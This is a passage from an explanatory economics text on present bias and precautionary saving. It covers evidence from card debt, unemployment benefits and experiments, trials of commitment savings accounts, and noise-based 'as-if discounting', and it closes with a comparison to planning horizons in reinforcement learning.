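| Ages 51 to 60, except where stated | Survey | β = 0.53, δ = 0.99 | β = 1, δ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with card debt, ages 21 to 30 | 64.0% | 60.5% | 30.9% |
| Share with card debt | 50.3% | 47.5% | 25.7% |
| Average card debt, as a share of average income | 10.4% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Wealth of households with card debt, in years of average income | 4.65 | 4.72 | 3.81 |
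| Wealth of households without card debt, in years of average income | 8.07 | 7.48 | 5.36 |

No single constant discount rate produces both the card debt and the wealth, though a high rate can produce the debt and a low one the wealth. Letting the rate differ between households lowers the exponential model's weighted error from 760 to 364, but the present-biased model's error is 77.

The estimate of β depends heavily on the assumed borrowing rate and asset return. When Laibson and colleagues assumed that card debt cost 6 percent and the illiquid asset returned 6.29 percent, as an earlier study had, their estimate of β rose to 1.04, which means no present bias. A patient household could sensibly borrow at 6 percent to keep an asset that earns slightly more. Households that expected such returns from their homes, even wrongly, might also borrow without being present-biased. In most other checks,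 β fell between 0.3 and 0.8. For college graduates it was 0.79, with a standard error of 0.22, so the estimate is statistically consistent with no present bias.

The estimate depends heavily on modeling choices. In an early version of the study, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2007) put the short-run discount rate at 40 percent a year, but it fell to 15 percent when they also estimated risk aversion instead of assuming a value. Estimates from other studies of real-world behavior also vary. One study of unemployed workers found a β of 0.40 for those with low incomes and 0.89 for those with high incomes. Of two studies of payday borrowers, one found 0.50 and the other between 0.74 and 0.83.

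Households without a cash buffer also tend to spend extra money quickly. The share of an extra dollar that a household spends within a given time is its marginal propensity to consume (MPC). In the fitted model, households in their twenties consume 31 percent of a $1,000 windfall within a year, and those in their fifties consume 13 percent. Maxted, Laibson and Moll (2025), in *Present bias amplifies the household balance-sheet channels of macroeconomic policy*, extend this work to show that present bias increases the effects of economic policy through household finances. Maxted (2025), in *Present Bias Unconstrained*, derives formulas for how present bias affects consumption, demand for illiquid assets and welfare. He describes a dilemma in which the bias can seriously harm people, but they have little power to limit it on their own.

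### When unemployment benefits run out

Card debt is only indirect evidence of present bias, since a patient household might also borrow after a run of bad luck. A fall in income on a known date is a better test, because anyone with a bank account can prepare for it by saving. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, examined such a fall using the accounts of 182,000 American households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. In most of the states they studied, benefits stopped after six months.

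Spending on everyday goods and services fell by 6 percent when unemployment began, then by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. In the month after benefits ended, it fell by 12 percent, more than in all the earlier months combined. Households spent 16 percent less on groceries and 14 percent less on out-of-pocket medical bills. Spending stayed low for at least five more months, so households were not just living off stored food.

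The timing of unemployment benefits affected spending. Florida paid benefits for only four months, and spending there dropped when they ended. In New Jersey, many workers received their last paycheck and first benefit payment close together, which raised average income by 10 percent for one month. Spending rose that month too, even though these workers had just lost their jobs and could expect their income to fall again.

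The standard buffer model does not predict the sudden drop. Households in the model become more worried with each month of failed job hunting and gradually cut their spending, so they have some savings left when benefits end. Limits on borrowing can't explain the drop either, because households can prepare for a fall in income without a loan. Ganong and Noel tested an extreme case in which a household starts with no savings and cannot borrow, and even this household cut its spending ahead of time.

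A simplified calculation shows how present bias removes this motive. In the study, household income averages 0.83 of its normal level during benefits and 0.54 afterward. Suppose a household in its last month of benefits has no savings, a relative risk aversion of 2, and a 26 percent chance of finding work by the next month. Suppose also that it looks only one month ahead. If β is 1, meaning no present bias, it should save about 0.11 of its normal income, or 14 percent of that month's income. If β is 0.5, it saves nothing.

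Bad news about jobs doesn't fully explain the drop in spending when benefits run out. People who reach that point have just failed to find work, and the failure is more discouraging because the chance of finding a job rose from 19 to 26 percent in the last month of benefits. But that rise would have to be more than twice as large to account for the drop.

Giving every household a β of 0.5 does not fit the data either, because spending then falls far too much. Ganong and Noel prefer a mixture in which about a quarter of people have a β near 0.5 and the rest have one near 0.9. The first group puts off looking for work, so it makes up about a third of those still unemployed when benefits are about to end. Income then falls by 35 percent. If a third of households cut their spending by that much and the others hardly changed theirs, average spending would fall by about 12 percent, which matches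 the data.

A second type of household gives a model more freedom to fit the data, so the researchers tested the two-type model on Florida data without adjusting it. Its error there was 169, compared with 406 for the standard model. They also tried giving some people a low δ instead of a low β. That version fit somewhat worse, and it had to assume that those people valued consumption a year ahead about 0.2 percent as much as consumption today.

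The bank records show that many people failed to prepare, but not why. Ganong and Noel note that people who hardly think about the future would produce the same pattern. A model in which people underestimate the coming fall in income also produced a sharp drop in spending, but smaller than the one in the records. Unemployed households added only about $20 a month to their Chase credit card debt, although many had plenty of unused credit. The life-cycle model predicts heavy card borrowing instead, and Ganong and Noel leave this mismatch as an open question.

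### What experiments on money and effort measure

Experiments usually find weaker present bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and corrected for the tendency to report striking results. It estimated a β of 0.94 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86).

The estimate of β for money is a poor guide to how people save, because β applies to when people enjoy or endure something, which may not be when they are paid. Suppose an experimenter offers someone $100 today or $105 next month. If they can borrow for a month at 2 percent, they should take the $105 and borrow what they want to spend now, even if their β is very low. If they have no cash or credit, they may take the $100 to pay the rent, even if their β is 1. In both cases, the choice reflects their finances more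 than their present bias.

Effort is harder than money to move between dates, because nobody can borrow finished tasks. An experimenter can ask people how many dull tasks they will do next week, then ask again when the day comes. One study of college students found a β of 0.97 for money and 0.89 for effort, and two later studies of effort found 0.83 and 0.82.

Present bias may differ less between money and other rewards than it appears to. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles and found that the type of reward was the main source of disagreement, but that its effect weakened after they corrected for selective reporting. For money, the estimates also depended on how long people waited for supposedly immediate payments. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*,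 Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) add that estimates can be wrong if researchers assume people foresee their own bias equally well for effort and money.

The choice of β strongly affects savings. The table below applies three of the estimates to the three-month example and to the two-period formula from the first section with a risk aversion of 3, a σ of 0.3 and a δ of 0.99.

| Source of the estimate | β | Shortfall from own plan in the third month | Saving in the two-period model, as a share of income |
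|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, money | 0.94 | 3% | 5.5% |
| Cheung and colleagues, other rewards | 0.75 | 14% | 1.8% |
| Laibson and colleagues, household wealth and debt | 0.53 | 31% | −4.0% (borrows) |

Without present bias, the household in the last column would save 6.6 percent of its income. A β of 0.75 removes most of that saving, and a β of 0.53 makes the household borrow. Even if worry about unknown events raised its σ to 0.4, a household with a β of 0.53 would save only about 1 percent. How much of that extra caution present bias cancels depends on which estimate of β is right.

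The lowest estimate is probably too low as a measure of present bias alone. An estimate of β from a life-cycle model also includes the effects of anything else that leads people to borrow but is left out of the model, such as mistakes. The model also treats the whole current year as "the present", which is longer than most people's temptations last. Laibson and colleagues suspect that with shorter periods, a β closer to 1 could produce the same card debt. But many of the experiments use college students, who may be less present-biased than the households in the survey.

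### When a lack of self-control raises saving

Studies of present bias usually compare people whose β is below 1 with people whose β equals 1. In *Over-Savings and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Salanié and Treich (2004; journal version 2006) object that this comparison mixes two effects. A lower β gives people a self-control problem, but it also makes them care less about every future date, so they unsurprisingly save less.

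To isolate the effect of self-control, Salanié and Treich modeled two people with the same present-biased preferences over three periods and compared how much each saves in the first period. Only one can commit to a spending plan at the start. The other knows that in the second period they will want to spend more than they now think best.

The second person expects to waste part of any savings, which makes saving less attractive. But the expected waste also leaves them effectively poorer later, which is a reason to save more. Which effect is stronger depends on prudence, P, and absolute risk aversion, A, which measures distaste for risks of a fixed size in dollars. If P is at least 2A at every level of consumption, the lack of self-control lowers saving, and if P is always below 2A, it raises saving.

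If someone consumes c and has constant relative risk aversion r, then P is (r + 1)/c and A is r/c, so P is below 2A whenever r is above 1. Most estimates of r for households are above 1, including the 1.9 from the life-cycle study. The exponential utility in the two-period formula also meets the condition, because its prudence equals its risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, r is 1, so the two effects cancel and both people save the same amount.

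The extra saving from being unable to commit is small with ordinary numbers. In the three-month example with a β of 0.5, but with a relative risk aversion of 2, a person who can commit saves $1,757 in the first month, and a person who cannot saves $1,768. Someone with a β of 1 would save $2,000, so caring less about the future reduces saving by more than $240, while being unable to commit adds back only $11.

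The extra $11 does little for the final month either. In the second month, the person who could not commit spends more than they would have liked and leaves $732 for the third. The person who committed has $879 left, and someone without present bias has $1,000.

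## Knowing one's own present bias, and commitment savings accounts

Someone who overspends every month may or may not expect to do so. In 1955, Robert Strotz studied plans that change over time, and economists have debated ever since how well people foresee such changes in themselves. They now describe each person with two values of β: the actual β, which determines what the person does when a date arrives, and the believed β, which is the value the person expects to have on later dates.

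*Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) classifies people by what they believe about their own β. A sophisticated person's believed β equals their actual β. A naive person believes their β is 1, so they expect to follow today's plan. In 1999, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin introduced the partially naive person, who expects some temptation but underestimates it.

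People who foresee their own overspending may want a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts their later choices, such as a savings account that stays locked until a chosen date. A naive person, who doesn't expect to overspend, sees no use for one.

### What awareness changes

The table below returns to the example of $3,000 for three months, with no interest and an actual β of 0.5.

| Relative risk aversion | Believed β | Saved in the first month | Expected to be left for the third month | Actually left |
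|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (naive) | $1,757 | $879 | $728 |
| 2 | 0.75 (partially naive) | $1,759 | $816 | $729 |
| 2 | 0.5 (sophisticated) | $1,768 | $732 | $732 |
| 0.5 | 1 (naive) | $1,000 | $500 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 (partially naive) | $987 | $355 | $197 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (sophisticated) | $931 | $186 | $186 |

A naive person saves as much in the first month as someone who can commit, because both expect to follow their plan. Salanié and Treich's result therefore also applies to awareness of one's own present bias. This awareness raises saving when relative risk aversion is above 1, because the wish to protect later months outweighs the expected waste, and lowers saving when relative risk aversion is below 1. In the table, awareness lowers saving by $69 when relative risk aversion is 0.5.

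When relative risk aversion is 2, full awareness adds only $4 to the third month. Locking up $879 until that month would add another $147. The sophisticated person would give up to $52 of the $3,000 for this lock. The partially naive person would give up only about $9, although the lock would help them just as much.

### How well people know themselves

Researchers measure how aware people are of their own present bias by the share of it they foresee, (1 − believed β)/(1 − β). The share is 0 for a naive person and 1 for a sophisticated one.

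For *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin paid 100 people to do dull transcription work over seven weeks. Participants chose how many tasks to do immediately and on later dates, and predicted their own future choices. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimated from the predictions that people understood only 9 to 18 percent of their bias, so on average they acted as if their β would be about 0.97 or 0.98.

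Payday borrowers seem to know themselves much better. For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 people taking out loans at 41 shops in Indiana, where borrowing $100 for two weeks typically costs $15. On average, borrowers estimated a 70 percent chance that they would borrow again within eight weeks, and 74 percent did. The researchers also asked 103 experts to guess the gap between these two figures, and the average answer was 30 percentage points.

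People could forecast their borrowing accurately by knowing their bills, without recognizing their own bias, so Allcott and colleagues also measured how much money borrowers would give up for the chance to earn $100 by staying out of payday debt for eight weeks. Suppose this reward would cut a borrower's chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. The borrower would collect $50 on average but forgo some loans they wanted, a loss they would value at about $10. Someone with no self-control problem and no aversion to risk would therefore value the offer at $40. Real borrowers valued it 30 percent more than such calculations implied, even though they disliked risk, so they apparently wanted help to borrow less. The researchers estimated an average believed β of 0.76 to 0.87 and an actual β of 0.74 to 0.83, which means borrowers foresaw between three-quarters and nine-tenths of their bias.

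Allcott and colleagues think experience could explain the contrast with the transcription workers. Payday loans are expensive, and borrowers face the same decision every few weeks, with a clear result. Those who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were right on average. This compares different people, so it does not prove that borrowers learned from experience. If they did, people should learn slowly about emergency savings, because a household may go years without needing them. Allcott and colleagues also found that people did not hold significantly more cash and other liquid assets in states that ban payday loans, although losing a source of emergency credit is a good reason to save.

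A person can make overoptimistic forecasts even if their preferences do not change over time. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) model someone whose patience varies at random and who may overestimate how often they will be patient. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has $3,000 for three months. This month they discount the next month by a factor of 0.5, and they expect next month's factor to be 1 with 90% probability and 0.5 with 10% probability. They save $1,481 and expect to have $716 left for the third month, on average. If the factor is 0.5 again, they have $494 left. These amounts are close to those for the naive person with a β of 0.5, who saved $1,500 and had $500 left. Chatterjee and Garrett show that full naivety is a limiting case of their model.

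Borrowers in Chatterjee and Garrett's model have a plan for each level of patience and follow it, so they can only be wrong about how likely each level is. Lenders in the model charge people for consuming early even when borrowers' beliefs are correct, so these charges do not by themselves show that borrowers are mistaken. By the model's standard, credit contracts often make people consume too late, whereas models of present bias usually find that people borrow too much and repay too late. But people who agree with their own later choices have no reason to want a locked account just for the lock, so demand for these accounts is evidence that at least some people have a self-control problem.

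### Trials of commitment accounts

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, ran the best-known trial of these accounts, working with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 clients an account that stayed locked until a date the client chose or until the balance reached an amount the client chose. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account, and 202 clients, or 28 percent, opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open one, but the difference among men was small and not statistically significant.

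After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer had raised their bank balances by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group had, or about 81 percent of what they had held at the start. The estimate was imprecise. Compared with clients whom the bank had only encouraged to save, the average gain was not statistically significant, though those assigned to the offer were 6 percentage points more likely to have raised their balances by over 20 percent. The gain may not have lasted. Dupas and Robinson (2013), in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, report that after two and a half years it had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 33 percent.

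The account stopped people from withdrawing money but did not make them deposit any, and half of the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos. A later Philippine trial, *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2020), tested an account with fixed weekly deposits. Clients chose their own penalty for falling more than two deposits behind. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the trial, 27 percent of those offered this account took it, compared with 42 percent of another group offered an account that only restricted withdrawals. Yet offering the weekly-deposit account raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, while offering the other account raised them by 148 pesos.

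Even so, 55 percent of the clients with weekly deposits defaulted and paid the penalty they had chosen, usually the equivalent of $3.50 to $7. John attributes this to clients overestimating their self-control and choosing penalties too small to discipline them. Suppose making a deposit means giving up 200 pesos' worth of enjoyment today for 240 pesos' worth later. If someone believes their β is 0.7, they expect a later penalty of 50 pesos to be enough, because 0.7 × (240 + 50) is 203. If their β is actually 0.5, making the deposit is worth only 145 pesos to them, so they skip it and lose the 50 pesos. Partial awareness can therefore be worse than none, because a fully naive person would not have agreed to a penalty and would have lost nothing.

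Locking savings has another drawback for people who need an emergency buffer, because it can stop them from spending the money in an emergency as well as on temptations. Dupas and Robinson studied this problem among 771 members of savings groups in rural Kenya. They randomly assigned the groups to one of four ways of saving for health costs, or to a control group that received only encouragement.

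| Device | How it worked | Used after a year | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Box | The saver kept a metal box and its key | 71% | At least 66% more spending on preventive health products |
| Lockbox | The saver kept the box, but a program officer kept the key | 66% | No clear effect |
| Health Pot | Members pooled money to buy each of them a health product in turn | 72% | At least 128% more spending on preventive health products |
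| Health Savings Account | The group's treasurer held each member's deposits for medical costs | 97% | About 12 points fewer people unable to afford treatment, from 31% |

The Safe Box worked even though its owner could open it at any time. Savers said that setting the money aside for health made it easier to refuse relatives and avoid luxuries. The Lockbox differed only in who held the key, and Dupas and Robinson conclude that for the average person, the drawback of losing access to the money outweighed the benefit of protecting it. The Health Savings Account reduced this drawback because the treasurer would release money to someone who was ill.

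The 16 percent of participants who gave present-biased answers in a survey did not benefit from the Safe Box or from earmarking alone. They did save through the Health Pot, where other members expected them to contribute at each meeting. Dupas and Robinson treat this finding as tentative, but it fits the Philippine evidence that present-biased people need help both to deposit money and to leave it in the account.

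Americans in an online experiment put more money into savings accounts with stricter limits on early withdrawal. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?*, gave 495 adults $50, $100 or $500 to divide between a freely accessible account and a commitment account. When both paid 22 percent interest, people put 39 percent of the money into a commitment account with a 10 percent penalty for early withdrawal, 45 percent into one with a 20 percent penalty, and 56 percent into one that banned early withdrawals. The difference between the two penalty accounts was not statistically significant, but the account with the ban attracted significantly more money than either.

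People who foresee their own temptation have a good reason for this preference. If they expect to withdraw the money early, a small penalty would only cost them money, while a ban on withdrawals would protect their savings. When the commitment account paid 23 percent interest, however, it attracted about 60 percent of the money regardless of its rules. Beshears and colleagues suggest that the higher rate attracted people who saw no need for restrictions and disliked strict ones, and that their preferences offset those of people who wanted restrictions.

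Participants were also dividing a small windfall and presumably had other money to use in an emergency, which many of the Kenyan savers did not. American retirement accounts have to serve both purposes, and their standard 10 percent penalty is a weak deterrent to early withdrawal. For every dollar that households under 55 put into these accounts in 2010, they took out 20 cents early with a penalty and 21 cents without one.

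### Why few people pay for commitment

Some apparent demand for commitment may be a mistake. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019; journal version 2022) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so economists would usually assume that the 49 percent who chose it wanted help with self-control. But when the researchers also offered $80 on condition that members went fewer than a certain number of times, 27 to 34 percent accepted, depending on the number. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less, and few people can have needed both.

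Some members may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have felt pressure to say yes. Even random errors inflate demand for an unpopular option. If 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly one time in ten, 14 percent will accept it.

In the gym study, members had an average β of 0.55 but a believed β of 0.84. Telling them about their past attendance, and that members tended to overestimate their visits, raised the share of their bias they foresaw from 30 to 49 percent. This information also made them less likely to accept contracts to exercise more. When a busy week could keep anyone from the gym, people who expected weak self-control also expected to lose the $80 more often.

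This objection applies to some of the savings results. Many of the Philippine clients who opened an account and never used it may have opened it only because it was offered. But random error and politeness do not easily explain why Americans put more money into stricter accounts. The gym members also valued an extra visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00, so they were somewhat aware of their problem, even if the contracts measured that awareness badly.

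Commitment devices are rare outside experiments, and Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, argues that they are usually worth little to the people who might buy them. In his main example, someone with a β of 0.7 has to do an hour-long chore, such as joining a retirement plan. The hour costs them from nothing to $40, depending on how busy they are that day, and each day of delay costs $5. Even a sophisticated person would rather wait for a quiet day than commit to doing the chore tomorrow. With costs this variable, Laibson's model implies that a commitment is never worth more than about $2 to a sophisticated person, whatever the daily cost of delay. For a partially naive person with a believed β of 0.85, the limit is under 50 cents. A setup cost of $5, including the hassle, would deter both.

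The argument that limited agents keep larger buffers holds only if they know their limits. To correct for present bias, they also need to know roughly how strong it is, or they may choose a penalty that costs them money without changing what they do. Their commitment device also needs a way to tell emergencies from temptations, such as the Kenyan treasurers' judgment. J-PAL (2021), a research center, reviewed twelve trials of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

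People can sometimes benefit from commitment without knowing that they need it. Laibson suggests that people choose employers by how well past workers have done, which favors firms that impose deadlines and compulsory retirement benefits without advertising them. A worker who has never noticed their own present bias may therefore still build up a pension. Such arrangements help much less with emergency savings, since few employers require workers to keep three months of expenses in cash.

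## How limited foresight can look like impatience

A person who cares equally about every month of their life can still act as if they were present-biased, because later months are harder to picture. Someone who cannot tell how badly they will need money next winter may treat the need as small and spend the money now. Limited computation could therefore lower saving even in an agent with no impatience or self-control problem.

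Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model an agent that looks impatient because its estimates of the future are noisy. They call this behavior as-if discounting.

### How noise shrinks the future

Suppose an agent wants to know u, the utility that a future event will bring. Its prior, which is what it believes about events of that kind before thinking about this one, has mean μ and variance v. The agent then imagines the event and arrives at an estimate s, which equals u plus a random error with mean zero and variance w.

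If both the prior and the error follow normal distributions, the agent's best estimate weights s and μ by their reliability, which is one divided by the variance:

estimate = (s/w + μ/v) / (1/w + 1/v) = μ + D × (s − μ), where D = v/(v + w)

When the agent imagines the event perfectly, w is zero and D is 1, so it relies entirely on s. As the noise grows, D falls toward zero and the estimate shrinks toward the prior mean. Errors cancel out over many estimates, so the average estimate is μ + D × (u − μ). If μ is zero, this is D × u. The agent then acts as if it multiplied future utility by a discount factor D, as the household in the two-period model did with its own D.

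Gabaix and Laibson assume that more distant events are harder to imagine. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to time, so that w = kt, then

D(t) = v/(v + kt) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = k/v

This is a hyperbola, and the discount rate it implies, α/(1 + αt), falls as events get further away in time. With an α of 0.1 per month, the agent seems to discount events that are about to happen at 10 percent a month and events ten months away at 5 percent a month.

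If all future events were equally hard to imagine, D would be the same for every date after the present. The agent would look exactly like someone with a β below 1 and a δ of 1. Some of the present bias economists have estimated could therefore be noise.

### Reversals without a wish for commitment

Suppose a household can spend some money on a holiday, which would bring 10 units of utility, or keep it for a boiler repair ten months later, which would bring 15. The household is perfectly patient, its prior mean is zero and its α is 0.1 per month. With perfect foresight, it would always choose the repair.

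| Time until the holiday | Average estimate for the holiday | Average estimate for the repair | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 3.3 | 3.8 | Repair |
| 10 months | 5.0 | 5.0 | Either |
| None | 10.0 | 7.5 | Holiday |

The household plans to keep the money and then spends it, as a present-biased household would. But it would not pay for an account that locked the money away, because it expects to have better information when the holiday arrives and would rather decide then. In this case the later choice is worse, because by then the household sees the holiday perfectly clearly while the repair is still ten months off. The household cannot know this in advance, and deciding with more information helps on average across all its choices.

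Gabaix and Laibson suggest that this may explain why people buy so few commitment devices, but it cannot explain why Americans in the experiment on withdrawal penalties put more money into stricter accounts. Gabaix and Laibson accept that noise and present bias coexist, and propose using experience to tell them apart. As people learn more about a type of decision, those who suffer from noise should become more patient, while those with present bias should start to want commitment.

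The model also predicts that better forecasters look more patient. An agent that imagines an event n times and averages the results divides the variance of its error by n. If the household in the example did this ten times, its α would fall to 0.01. When the holiday arrived, its average estimate for the repair would be 13.6 instead of 7.5, and it would usually keep the money. The extra computing would make it save more without changing its preferences.

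Gabaix and Laibson cite several studies in which people with higher IQ scores chose more patiently. This is weak evidence for their model, because people with higher scores may also have more money, which makes waiting easier. An experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova is more convincing. People who had an hour to think before dividing a task between now and later chose more patiently than people who had to decide at once. The contrast was even larger in monkeys, which seemed to discount rewards by 10 percent a second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when researchers presented a similar choice as a search for food.

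Another version of the model explicitly limits the agent's computation. An event has N features, and imagining one feature takes one step of thought for each month until the event. An agent with C steps can imagine C/t features of an event t months away, so D is C/(Nt), up to a maximum of 1. With 40 steps, an agent could imagine all 20 features of an event two months away, but only a fifth of them if the event were ten months away.

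### Why the prior determines the direction

In these examples, noise makes the agent save less because the prior mean is zero. Gabaix and Laibson also describe the opposite case, anti-discounting, in which an event seems more valuable the further away it is. This happens when the true value lies between zero and the prior mean. They expect it to be unusual and give three reasons for a prior mean near zero: good and bad events are both common, even pleasant events use up time or money, and people may judge an event by how it differs from what they expected.

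Gabaix and Laibson do not apply their model to emergency reserves, so this is an inference from it. Shrinking estimates toward a prior lowers saving only if the prior is below a reserve's true value. If the prior is above that value, worse foresight raises saving.

In the two-period model, with a risk aversion of 3 and a σ of 0.3, a household that saves nothing will value an extra dollar next year about 1.5 times as much as one now, on average. A patient household that knows this saves ln(1.5)/6, or 6.8 percent, of its income. Now suppose the household can only estimate this ratio, with a D of 0.5, and uses its estimate in the same formula.

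| Prior mean for the value of a dollar next year | Average estimate | Saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | −4.8% (borrows) |
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 13.5% |

A prior mean of zero is hard to defend for savings in general, since even a household with very poor foresight knows it will have to buy food next year. A prior mean of 1 seems more natural, because it means assuming next year will be like this one. A household with that prior loses almost half of its precautionary saving. If its foresight got worse, its saving would fall toward zero but it would never borrow, so it would be complacent about risk without seeming to care less about the future.

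The prior probably does understate the need in a particular emergency. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Most potholes do little damage, so the driver's prior for the change in utility from hitting one has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. The error in what the driver sees has a variance of 9. Hitting this pothole would actually lower utility by 4, but the driver expects a loss of only 1.3 on average. Steering around it would lower utility by 2, so the driver usually hits it. A household whose past repairs have all been cheap would underestimate an expensive one in the same way.

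A household that has often run short of money would have a more pessimistic prior, so noise would push it toward larger reserves. This is close to Grant and Quiggin's argument that a record of unpleasant surprises justifies extra caution. The arguments that limited foresight raises saving and that it lowers saving can therefore use the same model and differ only in the prior.

### Mistakes in tasks without any delay

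Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether difficult calculation alone can make people look impatient. They asked 500 people for the smallest early payment they would accept instead of a later one, such as $50 in 12 months. The same people also valued "atemporal mirrors" of these choices, in which the experimenters paid everything immediately. One mirror offered $50 "shrunk" by 4 percent 12 times. Its correct value is 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, and since nobody has to wait, any other answer is a mistake that costs money.

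People's choices followed nearly the same pattern in both tasks. They undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. With real delays, people's implied yearly impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of waiting. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 steps, 86 percent as much. Fitting the β and δ model to the mirror answers gave the correct δ of 0.96 per step but also a β of 0.85, although nothing in the task could produce present bias. People who made larger errors in the mirrors also tended to give more extreme answers about delays, with a correlation of 0.34.

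Enke and colleagues also made the delay tasks harder for another 302 people, by writing the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and allowing only 25 seconds for each list of choices. One year became "(6*2/3-3) years", for example, followed by similar expressions for zero months and zero days. These participants were less sure of their answers than people who saw the ordinary version. On average, they put the chance that they had misjudged their own preference at 35 percent, compared with 22 percent for the ordinary version. They were also more impatient over short delays, and their impatience fell more steeply as the delays grew.

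In the ordinary version, impatience declined only a tenth as much among people who were certain of their answers and gave the same answer twice as it did among the others. Enke and colleagues conclude that mistakes cause at least 90 percent of the decline. That figure is less reliable than the mirror results, because confident and consistent people may also have different preferences.

People overvalued the most distant payments, so these mistakes do not amount to general impatience. Both errors would occur if people pulled their estimates toward a middling first guess. Suppose someone first guesses that any shrunken $50 is worth $25, then averages that guess with their calculation. They would value $50 that had shrunk once at $36.50 instead of $48, and $50 that had shrunk 84 times at about $13 instead of $1.62. If people made the same errors with savings, they would neglect money they might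 need in a few months and overvalue money they would need in many years. That would fit households with enough retirement wealth but little cash, though the experiment did not study retirement wealth or cash savings.

The mirrors also do not explain all of the present bias. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four to six months further away, people's implied yearly impatience fell by about 4 percentage points, as expected if people give extra weight to the present. In the mirrors, the equivalent change raised implied impatience by about 4 points. Difficult arithmetic therefore cannot account for this effect, although it was much smaller than the present bias the fitted model suggested.

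It is unclear how far the results apply to household saving. The choices about delayed money were hypothetical. In a separate experiment with 500 people, the researchers used real food delivery vouchers and again found that impatience declined more steeply among people who doubted their answers, but the delays were at most a year. No participant had to decide how much to spend and how much to keep. Enke and colleagues think similar mistakes may affect decisions about real consumption, but leave the question open.

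### Planning horizons in machines

Computer programs that plan ahead face a similar problem. A reinforcement learning system may plan with a model of its surroundings estimated from experience. It multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor, γ, once for each step of delay, so γ works like δ. Programmers often translate γ into a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps and a γ of 0.5 to two.

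Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a program with an inaccurate model can make better decisions if it plans with a lower γ than the one used to score its decisions. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and scored every plan with a γ of 0.99. The program learned about each problem from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions. The γ that produced the best plans averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of only two or three steps, and it rose as the program received more data.

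Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a program loses by planning this way. If γ₀ is the true discount factor and R is the largest possible reward, then with probability 1 − p

loss ≤ R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2K/p)/(2n))

Here n is the number of times the program has tried each action in each situation. K is the number of situations times the number of actions times the number of plans that could be best at that γ. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it disappears when γ equals γ₀. The second is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows quickly with γ. The factor 2/(1 − γ)² is 12.5 when γ is 0.6 but 20,000 when γ is 0.99. Extra data reduces only the second term, so a longer horizon becomes worthwhile as data increases.

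A long horizon is risky because it increases the number of plans that could be best. When γ is zero, the best plan is always to take the largest immediate reward. Almost any plan could be best under some model of the world when γ is close to 1, so the chosen plan may look best only because of an error in the model.

Another of their experiments isolated the effect of limited computing power. The program knew the rules of a rock-collecting task exactly, but it could simulate only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. In each case it earned the most by looking a moderate number of steps ahead, and the best distance to look ahead grew with the number of simulations. None of these tasks was about holding reserves, but a program that looks only a few steps ahead has little reason to store anything for later. This source of apparent impatience should fade as systems gain data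 and computing power.

Later work connects the result to Gabaix and Laibson's model. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that lowering γ leads to the same decisions as keeping the true γ and shrinking the estimated model toward a prior in which every action has the same consequences. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.6 gives this prior a weight of 39 percent. Under this prior, nothing the program does now affects what happens next, so giving the prior weight makes any preparation look less useful. The method works badly when the program has much more data on some actions than others, because the implied prior is strongest for the actions with the most data, whereas a good forecaster would rely on it most for the actions with the least.

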